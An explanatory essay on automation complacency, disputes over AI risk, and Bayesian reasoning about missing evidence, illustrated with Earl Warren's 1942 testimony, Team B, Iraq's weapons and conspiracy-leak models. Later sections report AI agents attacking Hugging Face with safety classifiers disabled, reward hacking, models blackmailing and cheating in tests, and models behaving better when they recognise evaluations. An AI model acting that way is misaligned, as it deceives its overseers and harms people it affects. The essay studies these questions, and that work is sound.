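People who think a machine is reliable tend to check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

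In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant, apparently because they saw less reason to keep checking a consistent system.

A better tool can therefore lead to more mistakes in the finished work. Suppose a program makes errors in 10% of documents and its suspicious user catches 80% of them, so 2% of the documents go out with an error. She then switches to a program that makes errors in only 5% of documents. She is right that it is better, but she now catches only 30% of the errors, so 3.5% of the documents go out with one.

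Something similar may happen with language models. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used such tools at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The researchers relied on self-reports and did not experimentally change anyone's confidence. People may also have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, where checking was less necessary.

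Checking less is often sensible. People don't repeat every sum a calculator does, because errors are too rare to justify the time. Complacency becomes a problem when a missed error would be serious, or when the tool has become less reliable and its user hasn't noticed.

### Is AI a tool or a threat?

Whether people see an AI system as a tool or an enemy depends partly on how much they think it acts on its own. In *Can We Control It?*, Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck (2017) showed people a video of robots, telling some that the robots were autonomous and others that they depended on human commands. The first group found the robots more threatening to jobs, safety and what makes humans distinctive. Because the researchers varied the description, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey would be. But it tested reactions to robots on a screen, years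 before most people had used a chatbot.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines that stressed AI's catastrophic risks, its present-day harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. These headlines mentioned danger directly, so the experiments don't show how people would react to learning only that AI had become more capable.

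People can agree that AI will become very capable and still disagree about the danger. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. After long discussions, neither group moved much towards the other.

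Both groups expected AI to become extremely powerful eventually, and their forecasts for the next few years were fairly similar. They differed more about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics generally expected slower change, with time for people to notice problems and respond, and they thought it would be very hard for anything to kill everyone. The worried participants thought AI systems might develop aims that conflicted with ours and become too capable for people to control. Someone who overestimated AI's competence or underestimated society's ability to coordinate a response would be too worried.

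The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried participants put it at 40%.

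Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before, which is a reason to give the sceptics' timing less weight. It doesn't show that 20% was right, because people who misjudged a mathematics competition may still be right about whether governments can respond to a disaster. The study also provides little evidence of how common each view is, since it had only 22 participants and the researchers chose them because they disagreed.

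### The dispute over an AI botnet

A more specific disagreement began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could use a "persistent botnet" to take over the whole internet. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected responses from security experts.

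Some experts thought the danger was real. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage, and could affect the whole world by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of fast agents could cause serious disruption even if their decisions were merely adequate.

Others objected mainly to the idea of taking over the whole internet. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called this nearly impossible, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between the idea and the result. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed to the cost. An ordinary botnet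 runs cheaply on hijacked devices, but AI agents also need a model and a lot of computing power. A company that sells access to its model can cut the agents off. Attackers who run a free model themselves avoid this but still must pay for the computing.

These experts disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because they were often discussing different events. An attack could cause the billions of dollars in damage that Madduluri described without anyone controlling the whole internet. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, used no AI agents, but it spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Amodei's figure was at least 20 times as large, and his scenario also required the swarm to stay in control while defenders tried to remove it.

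Lee's objection is the most useful because it identifies something that would have to change. If agents could reliably steal computing power or customer accounts, cost would be much less of an obstacle. Sabin writes that Amodei appeared to be extrapolating from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that the safety classifiers meant to block dangerous requests were turned off for those agents. The attack is therefore a poor guide to what a model with working safeguards would do, though this limitation matters less for models whose safeguards an attacker can remove.

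It is also hard to dismiss either side as self-interested. Amodei's company sells AI but was calling for the industry to slow down. Most of the experts worked for companies that sell protection from hackers, and some of them supported him while others didn't. His prediction runs until September 2027 at the latest, so nobody can yet say whether it was wrong.

### The cost of being wrong

How worried someone should be also depends on the consequences of each mistake. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking if the probability is above 2%. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should therefore pay for it, while someone who puts it at 1% should not, even though both think the loss is unlikely.

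Needless alarm costs money and can create the danger people feared. If one state arms against missiles that don't exist, its rival may build real ones in response. The United States had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union by the mid-1960s, and Soviet leaders spent heavily to catch up. We can't attribute all of the American build-up to fear of a missile gap, since it continued after the intelligence agencies had corrected their estimates. With AI, needless alarm could lead governments to restrict useful systems, or make people ignore a later, correct warning.

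Missing a real danger can do far more harm, as it did when Germany went to war more than two years before the British chiefs of staff had thought it would be ready. But a large possible loss doesn't justify every precaution, because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to make a tiny probability seem decisive. Some precautions are worth taking whichever view of the botnet is right. When a software provider makes its updates harder to hijack, it reduces the damage from ordinary criminals even if no swarm ever arrives.

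## How belief in a competent actor changes what counts as evidence

How much new evidence should change an estimate of danger depends on what people already believe about the actor. Inspectors who find no weapons learn less if the government is good at hiding things than if it is careless. This reasoning is correct, but people can also use it to maintain almost any suspicion when they find no evidence.

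### What an empty search is worth

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence supports the hypothesis if this ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

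Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden weapons programme. If the programme exists, there is a 10% chance that experts at concealment run it and a 90% chance that ordinary officials do. A search has a 95% chance of finding nothing if experts run the programme and a 30% chance if ordinary officials run it. If there is no programme, the search is certain to find nothing.

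If the programme exists, the probability of an empty search is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.365. If it doesn't exist, the probability is 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0.365. The analyst's odds that the programme exists fall from 0.25 to about 0.09, a probability of 8.4%. The table extends the calculation to further searches, assuming that they are independent once we know who runs the programme.

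| Empty searches | Probability that the programme exists | Probability that experts run it, if it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 78% |

The analyst hasn't found any sign of expertise. The overall probability of an expertly hidden programme has risen only from 2% to about 2.2% after two searches. The last column rises because the empty searches have nearly ruled out a badly hidden programme.

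A colleague who started out 90% sure that the programme existed, but otherwise agreed with the analyst, would still give it a 61% chance after two searches. But she would now think it slightly more likely than not that experts ran it. People who stop believing in the programme will probably stop talking about it, so the remaining believers will describe an increasingly competent adversary even though nobody has seen it do anything.

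Each empty search also counts for less than the one before. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.365 for the first search to 0.47 for the second and 0.64 for the third. If the analyst had initially thought it 80% likely that experts would run any such programme, two empty searches would have lowered the probability that the programme exists from 20% to only about 16%.

An empty search does not make the programme more likely in any of these cases. Silence supports a plot only if silence is more likely with the plot than without it, which is sometimes true. In late 1941, Japan's aircraft carriers kept radio silence on their way to Pearl Harbor, and American naval intelligence lost track of them. Analysts assumed the carriers were in home waters, because similar silences had occurred when they were there before.

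### Sabotage that had not happened

Eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren told a congressional committee that he feared sabotage by people of Japanese ancestry because there had been none in California since the war began. In his *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* (1942), he called this absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought the enemy was saving its sabotage for a chosen date. The committee's chairman agreed that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves early.

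Part of this argument is sound. A disciplined group of saboteurs would wait for orders and an undisciplined one might not, so eleven quiet weeks are evidence for a disciplined plot over a careless one. But they can still be evidence against there being a plot. Suppose a disciplined plot and a careless plot each had a 5% chance of existing, and the probability of eleven quiet weeks was 98% with a disciplined plot, 30% with a careless one and 90% with neither, since someone might commit sabotage alone. The quiet weeks would then raise the probability of a disciplined plot from 5% to 5.6%, but lower the probability of any plot from 10% to 7.3%.

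A simple check can catch this mistake. If a burned bridge would have made Warren more confident that a plot existed, the absence of burned bridges should have made him at least slightly less confident. Warren did say that scattered sabotage would have alerted the authorities and so prevented a larger attack later. That is a reason to think the sabotage would have made a plot less likely to succeed, but not less likely to exist.

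Warren treated a lack of informants the same way. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about disloyal activity, and they all said no. He found this almost unbelievable, because German and Italian residents had volunteered such information. But Japanese residents may have had little to report, or may have reported to the FBI, which ran these investigations.

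Warren's positive evidence was a set of maps showing Japanese-owned or Japanese-occupied land near beaches, airfields, railways, highways, power lines and water pipes. With a list that long, many farms in a coastal county would be near something on it. Warren accepted that many people were there by coincidence, but not that all of them were. He made one useful comparison, between the Santa Maria Valley, which had both strategic sites and Japanese residents, and the equally fertile Santa Ynez Valley, which had neither. But two valleys are a small sample, and immigrants often settle near people they already know. When a congressman asked whether the farmers near aircraft factories might simply have been shrewd investors, Warren said it was possible but doubted it.

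The government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. A federal commission later found no documented case of sabotage or espionage by them. The removal might have prevented sabotage, and the major attack Warren expected to accompany it never came, so this finding alone doesn't refute him. Hawaii is a better test because Japan did attack it, and most residents of Japanese ancestry there remained free throughout the war. Investigators found no sabotage by them. Some of this evidence already existed when Warren testified, although false rumours of sabotage at Pearl Harbor were also circulating.

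### A submarine detector nobody had seen

In 1976 the CIA's director had a group of outside experts, known as Team B, review the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the members were chosen because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than most analysts did.

One question was whether the Soviet Union could find the American submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which the United States relied on to strike back after a nuclear attack. Navies usually find submarines by sound, but the Soviets lagged in this technology and put a lot of effort into other methods. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020), which describes a declassified CIA report, mentions magnetic detection and radar meant to detect disturbances on the water's surface. The official estimate in 1975 was that the Soviets had little chance of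 finding and tracking submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

Team B thought that after so much Soviet research, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". From this, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems that did not rely on sound.

The absence of a visible Soviet system for finding submarines without sound is puzzling only if that much research would normally have produced one. If the task is extremely hard, the absence is to be expected. Team B had good reason to think that American intelligence might have missed something, because the official estimates reported large gaps in what was known about Soviet research. Such gaps make the absence weaker evidence against a hidden system. They move the likelihood ratio closer to 1 but not above it, so they don't turn the absence into evidence for a hidden system.

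Team B was right that the probability of Soviet success was not zero, and partly right about deployment. GeoGarage (2017) reports that the Soviets fitted attack submarines with a device called SOKS, which could detect another submarine's wake. But to prevent the United States from striking back, the Soviets would have needed to find a whole fleet scattered across the oceans, which is much harder than following one submarine's wake. GeoGarage also quotes a 1974 intelligence report stating that methods other than sonar were unlikely to work at long range.

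Team B also suggested that a wish to protect the American submarine missile programme might explain the official estimate's confidence. That motive would be a reason to trust the estimate less, but it would not be evidence that a Soviet detector existed. Readers had a similar reason to be careful with Team B because of how its members were chosen.

The same report discusses the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that could reach the United States more easily if it refuelled in flight. Team B acknowledged evidence that the Soviets meant to use it closer to home, including how few tanker aircraft they had and how little refuelling practice anyone had seen. It answered that the Soviets could build more tankers fairly quickly, and that the bomber's real purpose might become clear only when they had more of them. Both points were reasonable, but together they meant that little of what the Soviets failed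 to do in 1976 could count as evidence against an intercontinental role.

### Iraq's missing weapons

American analysts had stronger grounds for expecting concealment in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been much larger than Western intelligence agencies had realised. In 1995, after years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had also produced biological weapons.

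In an October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many important points, but judged that they were seeing only part of Iraq's effort because Iraq was working hard to hide the rest. They therefore treated the gaps in their evidence partly as a result of Iraqi skill.

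United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war began in March 2003. Some were at sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested. Finding nothing at such a site is especially informative, because it also casts doubt on the source that named it. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

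The 700 inspections were not 700 independent searches. If Iraq had kept its weapons in trucks that were always moving, inspectors would have learned little more from searching 100 buildings than from searching one. The American government did claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. This claim could have explained why the inspectors found nothing, but it was also specific enough for investigators to check, and after the invasion they found no such laboratories.

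Some of the evidence fitted both explanations about equally well. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the Security Council a recording of one Iraqi officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, and presented it as evidence of concealment. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study based on captured documents and interviews, concluded that the officers were trying to ensure that nothing left over from the old programmes would arouse suspicion. A government with hidden weapons would want to remove such words before an inspection, but so would one that had destroyed its weapons and feared nobody would believe it.

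The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It did find some old chemical munitions. The group also thought Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had such weapons, so he was partly responsible for the suspicion.

Better reasoning would probably not have given the right answer. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis argued that careful analysts should have been much less certain that Iraq had active programmes, but would probably still have thought it likely. That belief was a reasonable starting point for the agencies in 2002. Their more serious mistake was to discount later evidence against it because Iraq had a reputation for deception.

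### How much distrust a theory needs

The philosopher Brian Keeley asked in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) when it becomes unreasonable to explain away missing evidence. He thought this was sometimes reasonable. Unlike the particles that physicists study, the officials involved in the Watergate and Iran–Contra scandals tried to mislead investigators. Someone who suspects powerful people of a cover-up should expect some evidence to be missing and some to be false.

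Keeley objected to how much distrust conspiracy theories require. If the police find no evidence of a plot, a believer can say that the police are part of it. If journalists then investigate and agree with the police, the believer has to include the journalists too, and perhaps later the courts. Eventually the believer distrusts so many people and institutions that they have little reason to believe anything, including the reports that first made the official account seem doubtful. A plot with more participants also has more people who might reveal it, which the physicist David Robert Grimes has tried to model.

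Another philosopher, Lee Basham, replied in *Living with the Conspiracy* (2001) that Keeley assumed too much about how trustworthy public institutions are. If their trustworthiness is in dispute, a theory can't be unreasonable merely because it requires us to distrust them. This objection is strong in a country where the government controls the press and the courts. People can also distrust an institution selectively, believing a government's weather forecasts but not its war reports.

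We can use Keeley's argument to compare two explanations of the same event, but not to find the point at which distrust becomes excessive. If both explanations fit the evidence equally well, but one requires a few officials to have lied and the other requires every newspaper in the country to have lied too, the first is much more likely.

### Protecting a belief by changing a smaller one

Scientists also explain away evidence, sometimes successfully. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and observers soon found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Some astronomers reported seeing it, but it didn't exist. Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained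 the orbit.

In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) used these cases to introduce a model of why people keep their beliefs when the evidence seems to contradict them. People hold a central hypothesis, such as "the programme exists", together with auxiliary hypotheses that connect it to what they expect to see, such as "our inspectors would find it". An empty search shows only that both can't be true, so people have to decide which one to reject.

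Gershman took his main equation from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Call the central hypothesis h, the auxiliary hypothesis a and the contrary evidence d. The probability of h after seeing d is

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

The equation removes the case in which h and a are both true, then rescales the probabilities of the other cases to sum to 1. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the programme exists and thinks there is a 50% chance that the inspectors are good enough to find it if it does. After an empty search, they should still be 82% sure. Someone who was equally sure of the programme but put the inspectors' chance of being good enough at 90% should fall to 47%. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting points. If either still believes in the programme, they must also conclude that the inspectors weren't good enough.

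The equation assumes that every remaining explanation fits the evidence perfectly. My earlier example is less extreme, since even experts had a 5% chance of being caught each time.

Gershman defended the assumption with evidence that people prefer explanations that make an outcome nearly certain. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something else was blocking it.

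Conspiracy theories often need a series of these auxiliary hypotheses. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration records don't show it. If they say someone falsified the records, they have to explain who did so and why. Every addition makes the story less probable, because all the parts have to be true. Gershman points out that a complicated theory can still be worth believing if it predicts the evidence well enough to make up for this. Holocaust denial doesn't predict the evidence nearly well enough, because an enormous amount of documentary and physical evidence contradicts it.

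People can adjust sensibly when they know that someone may be interfering with what they see. In an experiment by Gershman and colleagues, players looked for gold by choosing between two mines. Some heard that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and others that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold, but nobody knew when this happened. Players learned more from finding rocks when the hidden actor was the tycoon, who would never have put them there. However, the researchers had told players what the hidden actor wanted, while people who suspect a conspiracy usually have to guess.

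The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that people change their beliefs in this rational way. He thinks belief change works more like a psychological immune system, which protects people from threats. On this view, an analyst may blame the inspectors because admitting a mistake would be painful, not because she already doubted them. Gershman accepts that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same observations, and says nobody has yet done the systematic study needed to test his account.

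One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask people beforehand how likely a search is to succeed. If an analyst gives inspectors a 70% chance of finding the weapons, and decides only after they fail that they never had a chance, she isn't following Gershman's equation. Writing the estimate down would also make it harder for her to change it without noticing.

### Can anyone test a prediction of AI catastrophe?

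People who warn about AI face a similar accusation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will develop aims very different from ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this theory makes no testable predictions about current AI systems. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

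Barnett and colleagues wanted a theory that had passed tests on earlier systems. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They pointed out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence because developers train AI systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do that too.

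The cookies example shows that the mere possibility of a hidden motive is not enough reason to suspect one. But we dismiss the idea of a poisoner mainly because we know a lot about colleagues, and hardly any of them poison people. We have no similar record for AI systems much more capable than people, so the two sides can reasonably start from different probabilities. If an AI system would seem friendly whether or not its aims were safe, its friendliness should not change either side's estimate much.

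An absence of incidents should still lower confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory a little. They cite cases of AI systems blackmailing people in tests and cheating on programming tasks as evidence for it. If such cases make the theory more likely, their absence has to make it less likely, as with the burned bridges in California. Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance, and gives a 10% chance to an incident that would raise this to 40%. If no incident occurs, the probability should fall to about 18%. Barnett and colleagues don't accept that the reported incidents support the theory, because they think blackmail and cheating are typically human behaviour and not signs of alien aims.

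Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* raised several objections. One was that an AI system's aims don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a person with ordinary selfish aims and enormous power would be dangerous too. Another was that logical arguments also count as reasons, particularly if the dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems. One commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in today's models, critics dismiss the experiments as artificial.

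These objections are reasonable, but if, as the second says, today's systems would behave the same way whether or not the theory is true, their behaviour can't support the theory either. The case for the theory then depends on its arguments, which the commenters also disputed. Barnett and colleagues had argued that developers can shape an AI system more precisely than evolution shaped humans, because training adjusts every part of the network directly, while evolution could change only genes. One commenter replied that developers make these adjustments with a fairly simple rule, and so have much less control over the result than this suggests.

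Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* explains falsifiability with likelihood ratios. In its example, Grek gives a 95% chance that a rock will fall when let go, while Thag gives only 33% because he thinks it could just as easily go up or do something else. When it falls, the likelihood ratio favours Grek by about three to one. Grek gains more because she risked being badly wrong. A theory of AI that allows for any behaviour before the catastrophe is like Thag's, so it gains little support whatever happens.

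How useful a prediction is as a test also depends on what the rival view predicts. Someone who expected AI systems to act on their own for long periods has predicted better than someone who thought they would remain passive tools. But two people who expect capable agents, and disagree only about whether we can control them, may make nearly the same predictions for years. The worried participants and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were roughly in this situation.

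The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to use as a test because neither side in this dispute had clearly ruled it out. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well, as one of the most plausible future risks, and the agents were trying to get passing scores. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the agents had pursued an aim their developers never intended. The attack is evidence against the view that agents would stay within their limits. Barnett and colleagues expect repeated testing and correction to make AI safer, so a better test of their position would be whether developers can keep fixing such problems as models improve.

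### Testing whether models hide their behaviour

The claim that an AI system behaves well only because it knows it is being tested can sound like Warren's argument about sabotage, but researchers can measure how well models recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Developers have also reported that models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, though how often varies widely between models and tests.

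A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, because it may behave exactly as it would otherwise, or worse because it thinks the situation is fictional. Researchers therefore have to change how likely the model is to recognise the test and see whether its behaviour changes. They can do this by making the test more realistic or by interfering with the model's internal activity. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, but not that it had a secret plan. Suppressing those patterns may also have affected other parts of its behaviour.

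Good behaviour can be much stronger evidence of good aims when tests are harder to recognise. Suppose a model with bad aims passes every test it recognises and half of those it doesn't, while a model with good aims always passes. If the bad model recognises 90% of tests, it will pass ten independent tests in a row with probability 0.60. If it recognises only 20%, that probability is 0.006. Someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has bad aims should lower that estimate to 13% after ten passes in the first case, and to about 0.15% in the second.

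The calculation requires knowing how often the model recognises a test, but the model may recognise one without writing that down. Researchers who count only the times it writes this down could think they are in the second case when they are in the first.

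## Telling real coordination from apparent coordination

People who have learned to doubt claims of hidden plans will often be right, but they can be badly wrong. In 1944 the American government had more than 100,000 people working to build the atomic bomb without the newspapers finding out, and a sceptic at the time could have argued that no government could do this.

### Large secrets that lasted

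The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes how its main sites were remote and surrounded by fences and guarded checkpoints, and how the FBI checked each worker's background. Most workers knew only what their own job required. Many of those who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what the uranium was for when they heard about Hiroshima. One general, Leslie Groves, commanded the whole project, so its parts could fit together without most workers knowing how.

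Project officials kept the bomb secret from the American public, but information still leaked to the Soviet Union. An official history quoted in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) counts over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who weren't supposed to have it, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about weapon design, and another scientist, Theodore Hall, supplied material that confirmed it, according to the US Department of Energy. Project officials didn't know this, and in 1944 they wrote that they had prevented any substantial leak, as Aftergood (2014) reports in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

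The American tobacco companies coordinated without a single leader. In December 1953, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of most of the leading companies met in New York and hired the same public relations firm. For decades afterwards, the industry funded research and publicity that made the danger seem uncertain. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. They were competitors, but all of them would lose sales if smokers accepted that cigarettes cause cancer. They didn't need complete secrecy, because scientists had already published much of the evidence. The companies only had to keep enough people in doubt and hide what their own researchers and executives knew.

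The surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 had a chain of command and staff who risked prison if they talked, but parts of the story had still come out earlier. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, but the public had no documents to prove it. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's documents contradicted him three months later. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that a leak often fails to turn an allegation into an accepted fact, and the allegation about phone records took seven years to become one.

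### How long can a large group keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a conspiracy would last. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a small probability p of giving it away in any year. The probability that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of leaks and assumed that a single leak would expose the secret. The probability of exposure by year t is then

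L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, an NSA programme that collected data from internet companies. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about it for six years, which gives a p of 0.00000409, or about one leak per 250,000 people per year. The table shows how long it would take to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The last column uses the same p but adds up each person's risk.

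| People who know | Years, Grimes's formula | Years, adding up each person's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 730 | 730 |
| 22,000 | 35 | 33 |
| 411,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 million | 3.0 | 0.07 |

The columns differ for large groups because Grimes treated the probability of a leak in a year, which can't exceed 1, as the expected number of leaks, which has no such limit. Under his formula, a secret shared by everyone on Earth would still take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This mistake makes large conspiracies look safer than they should, so correcting it would strengthen his argument against them.

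The answer depends mostly on two guesses, how many people knew about PRISM and how many would have known about a Moon landing hoax. Grimes tested the hoax theory with 411,000 people, his figure for NASA's peak workforce, while Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been in a position to reveal it. With 300 people, the formula takes about 2,400 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. But Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that perhaps only hundreds of people at the NSA, or even tens, knew about PRISM. If 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher, and 300 people at NASA would reach a 95% chance of exposure in about 26 years.

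Grimes's three cases are also a biased sample, as he acknowledged, because they include only secrets that came out. Hall's spying shows how long a secret can last. The FBI learned of it in the early 1950s, but according to the Department of Energy, the government dropped the matter because a trial would have exposed VENONA, its secret work on decoding Soviet messages. A 1960 study of publicly exposed spies would therefore have missed him.

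Leaks also don't always expose a secret. Even if all 125,000 people had worked on the Manhattan Project for three full years, its 1,500 leaks would be about four per 1,000 people per year. That rate is roughly a thousand times Grimes's p, yet the public didn't find out.

People don't leak independently either, although Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still assumes they do. One disclosure may encourage others, and one prosecution may silence a whole department. If leaks cluster, more secrets will have no leaks than the formula predicts for the same average number of leaks. The later paper corrects another error, which nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. Grimes's original curves showed the total probability of exposure falling as conspirators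 died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed.

The model is still useful against theories that require a great many people to know the truth, but it is little help against theories about small plots. Ross (2022) notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments from leaks can't rule out a small group that never needs new members. A theory that a few executives hid a report is therefore much harder to dismiss this way than a theory that every climate scientist is lying.

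### Comparing accounts with independent users

Researchers can sometimes look for coordination without waiting for someone to reveal it. On social media, they can check how accounts behave for signs of information operations, which are organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method. Researchers choose something accounts might share, such as links, images or hashtags, and measure how similar each pair of accounts is. They then connect the unusually similar pairs and look for groups. In one case, 23 Twitter accounts took the same username within five days. Independent users would hardly ever do that, so it is stronger evidence of coordination than sharing a popular joke, which thousands of them may do.

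Researchers therefore need to know how similar independent users would be. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, estimated this by randomly assigning hashtags to accounts, allowing for how active each account was and how popular each hashtag was. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the less active pair, fewer than 1% of the random assignments produced a similarity that high. For the more active pair, over 90% did, because people who post constantly will share many popular hashtags by chance.

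A 1% result can be misleading when there are many pairs, because about 8,000 of 800,000 independent pairs would look this unusual by chance. Silva and colleagues dealt with this partly by combining evidence from links, hashtags and reposts, and from all of an account's partners. Given a random account from an operation and a random ordinary account, their best method ranked the first as more suspicious about 75% of the time, averaged over nine operations. The figure was 97% for the Cuban operation and 34% for one of the Iranian ones, which is worse than guessing.

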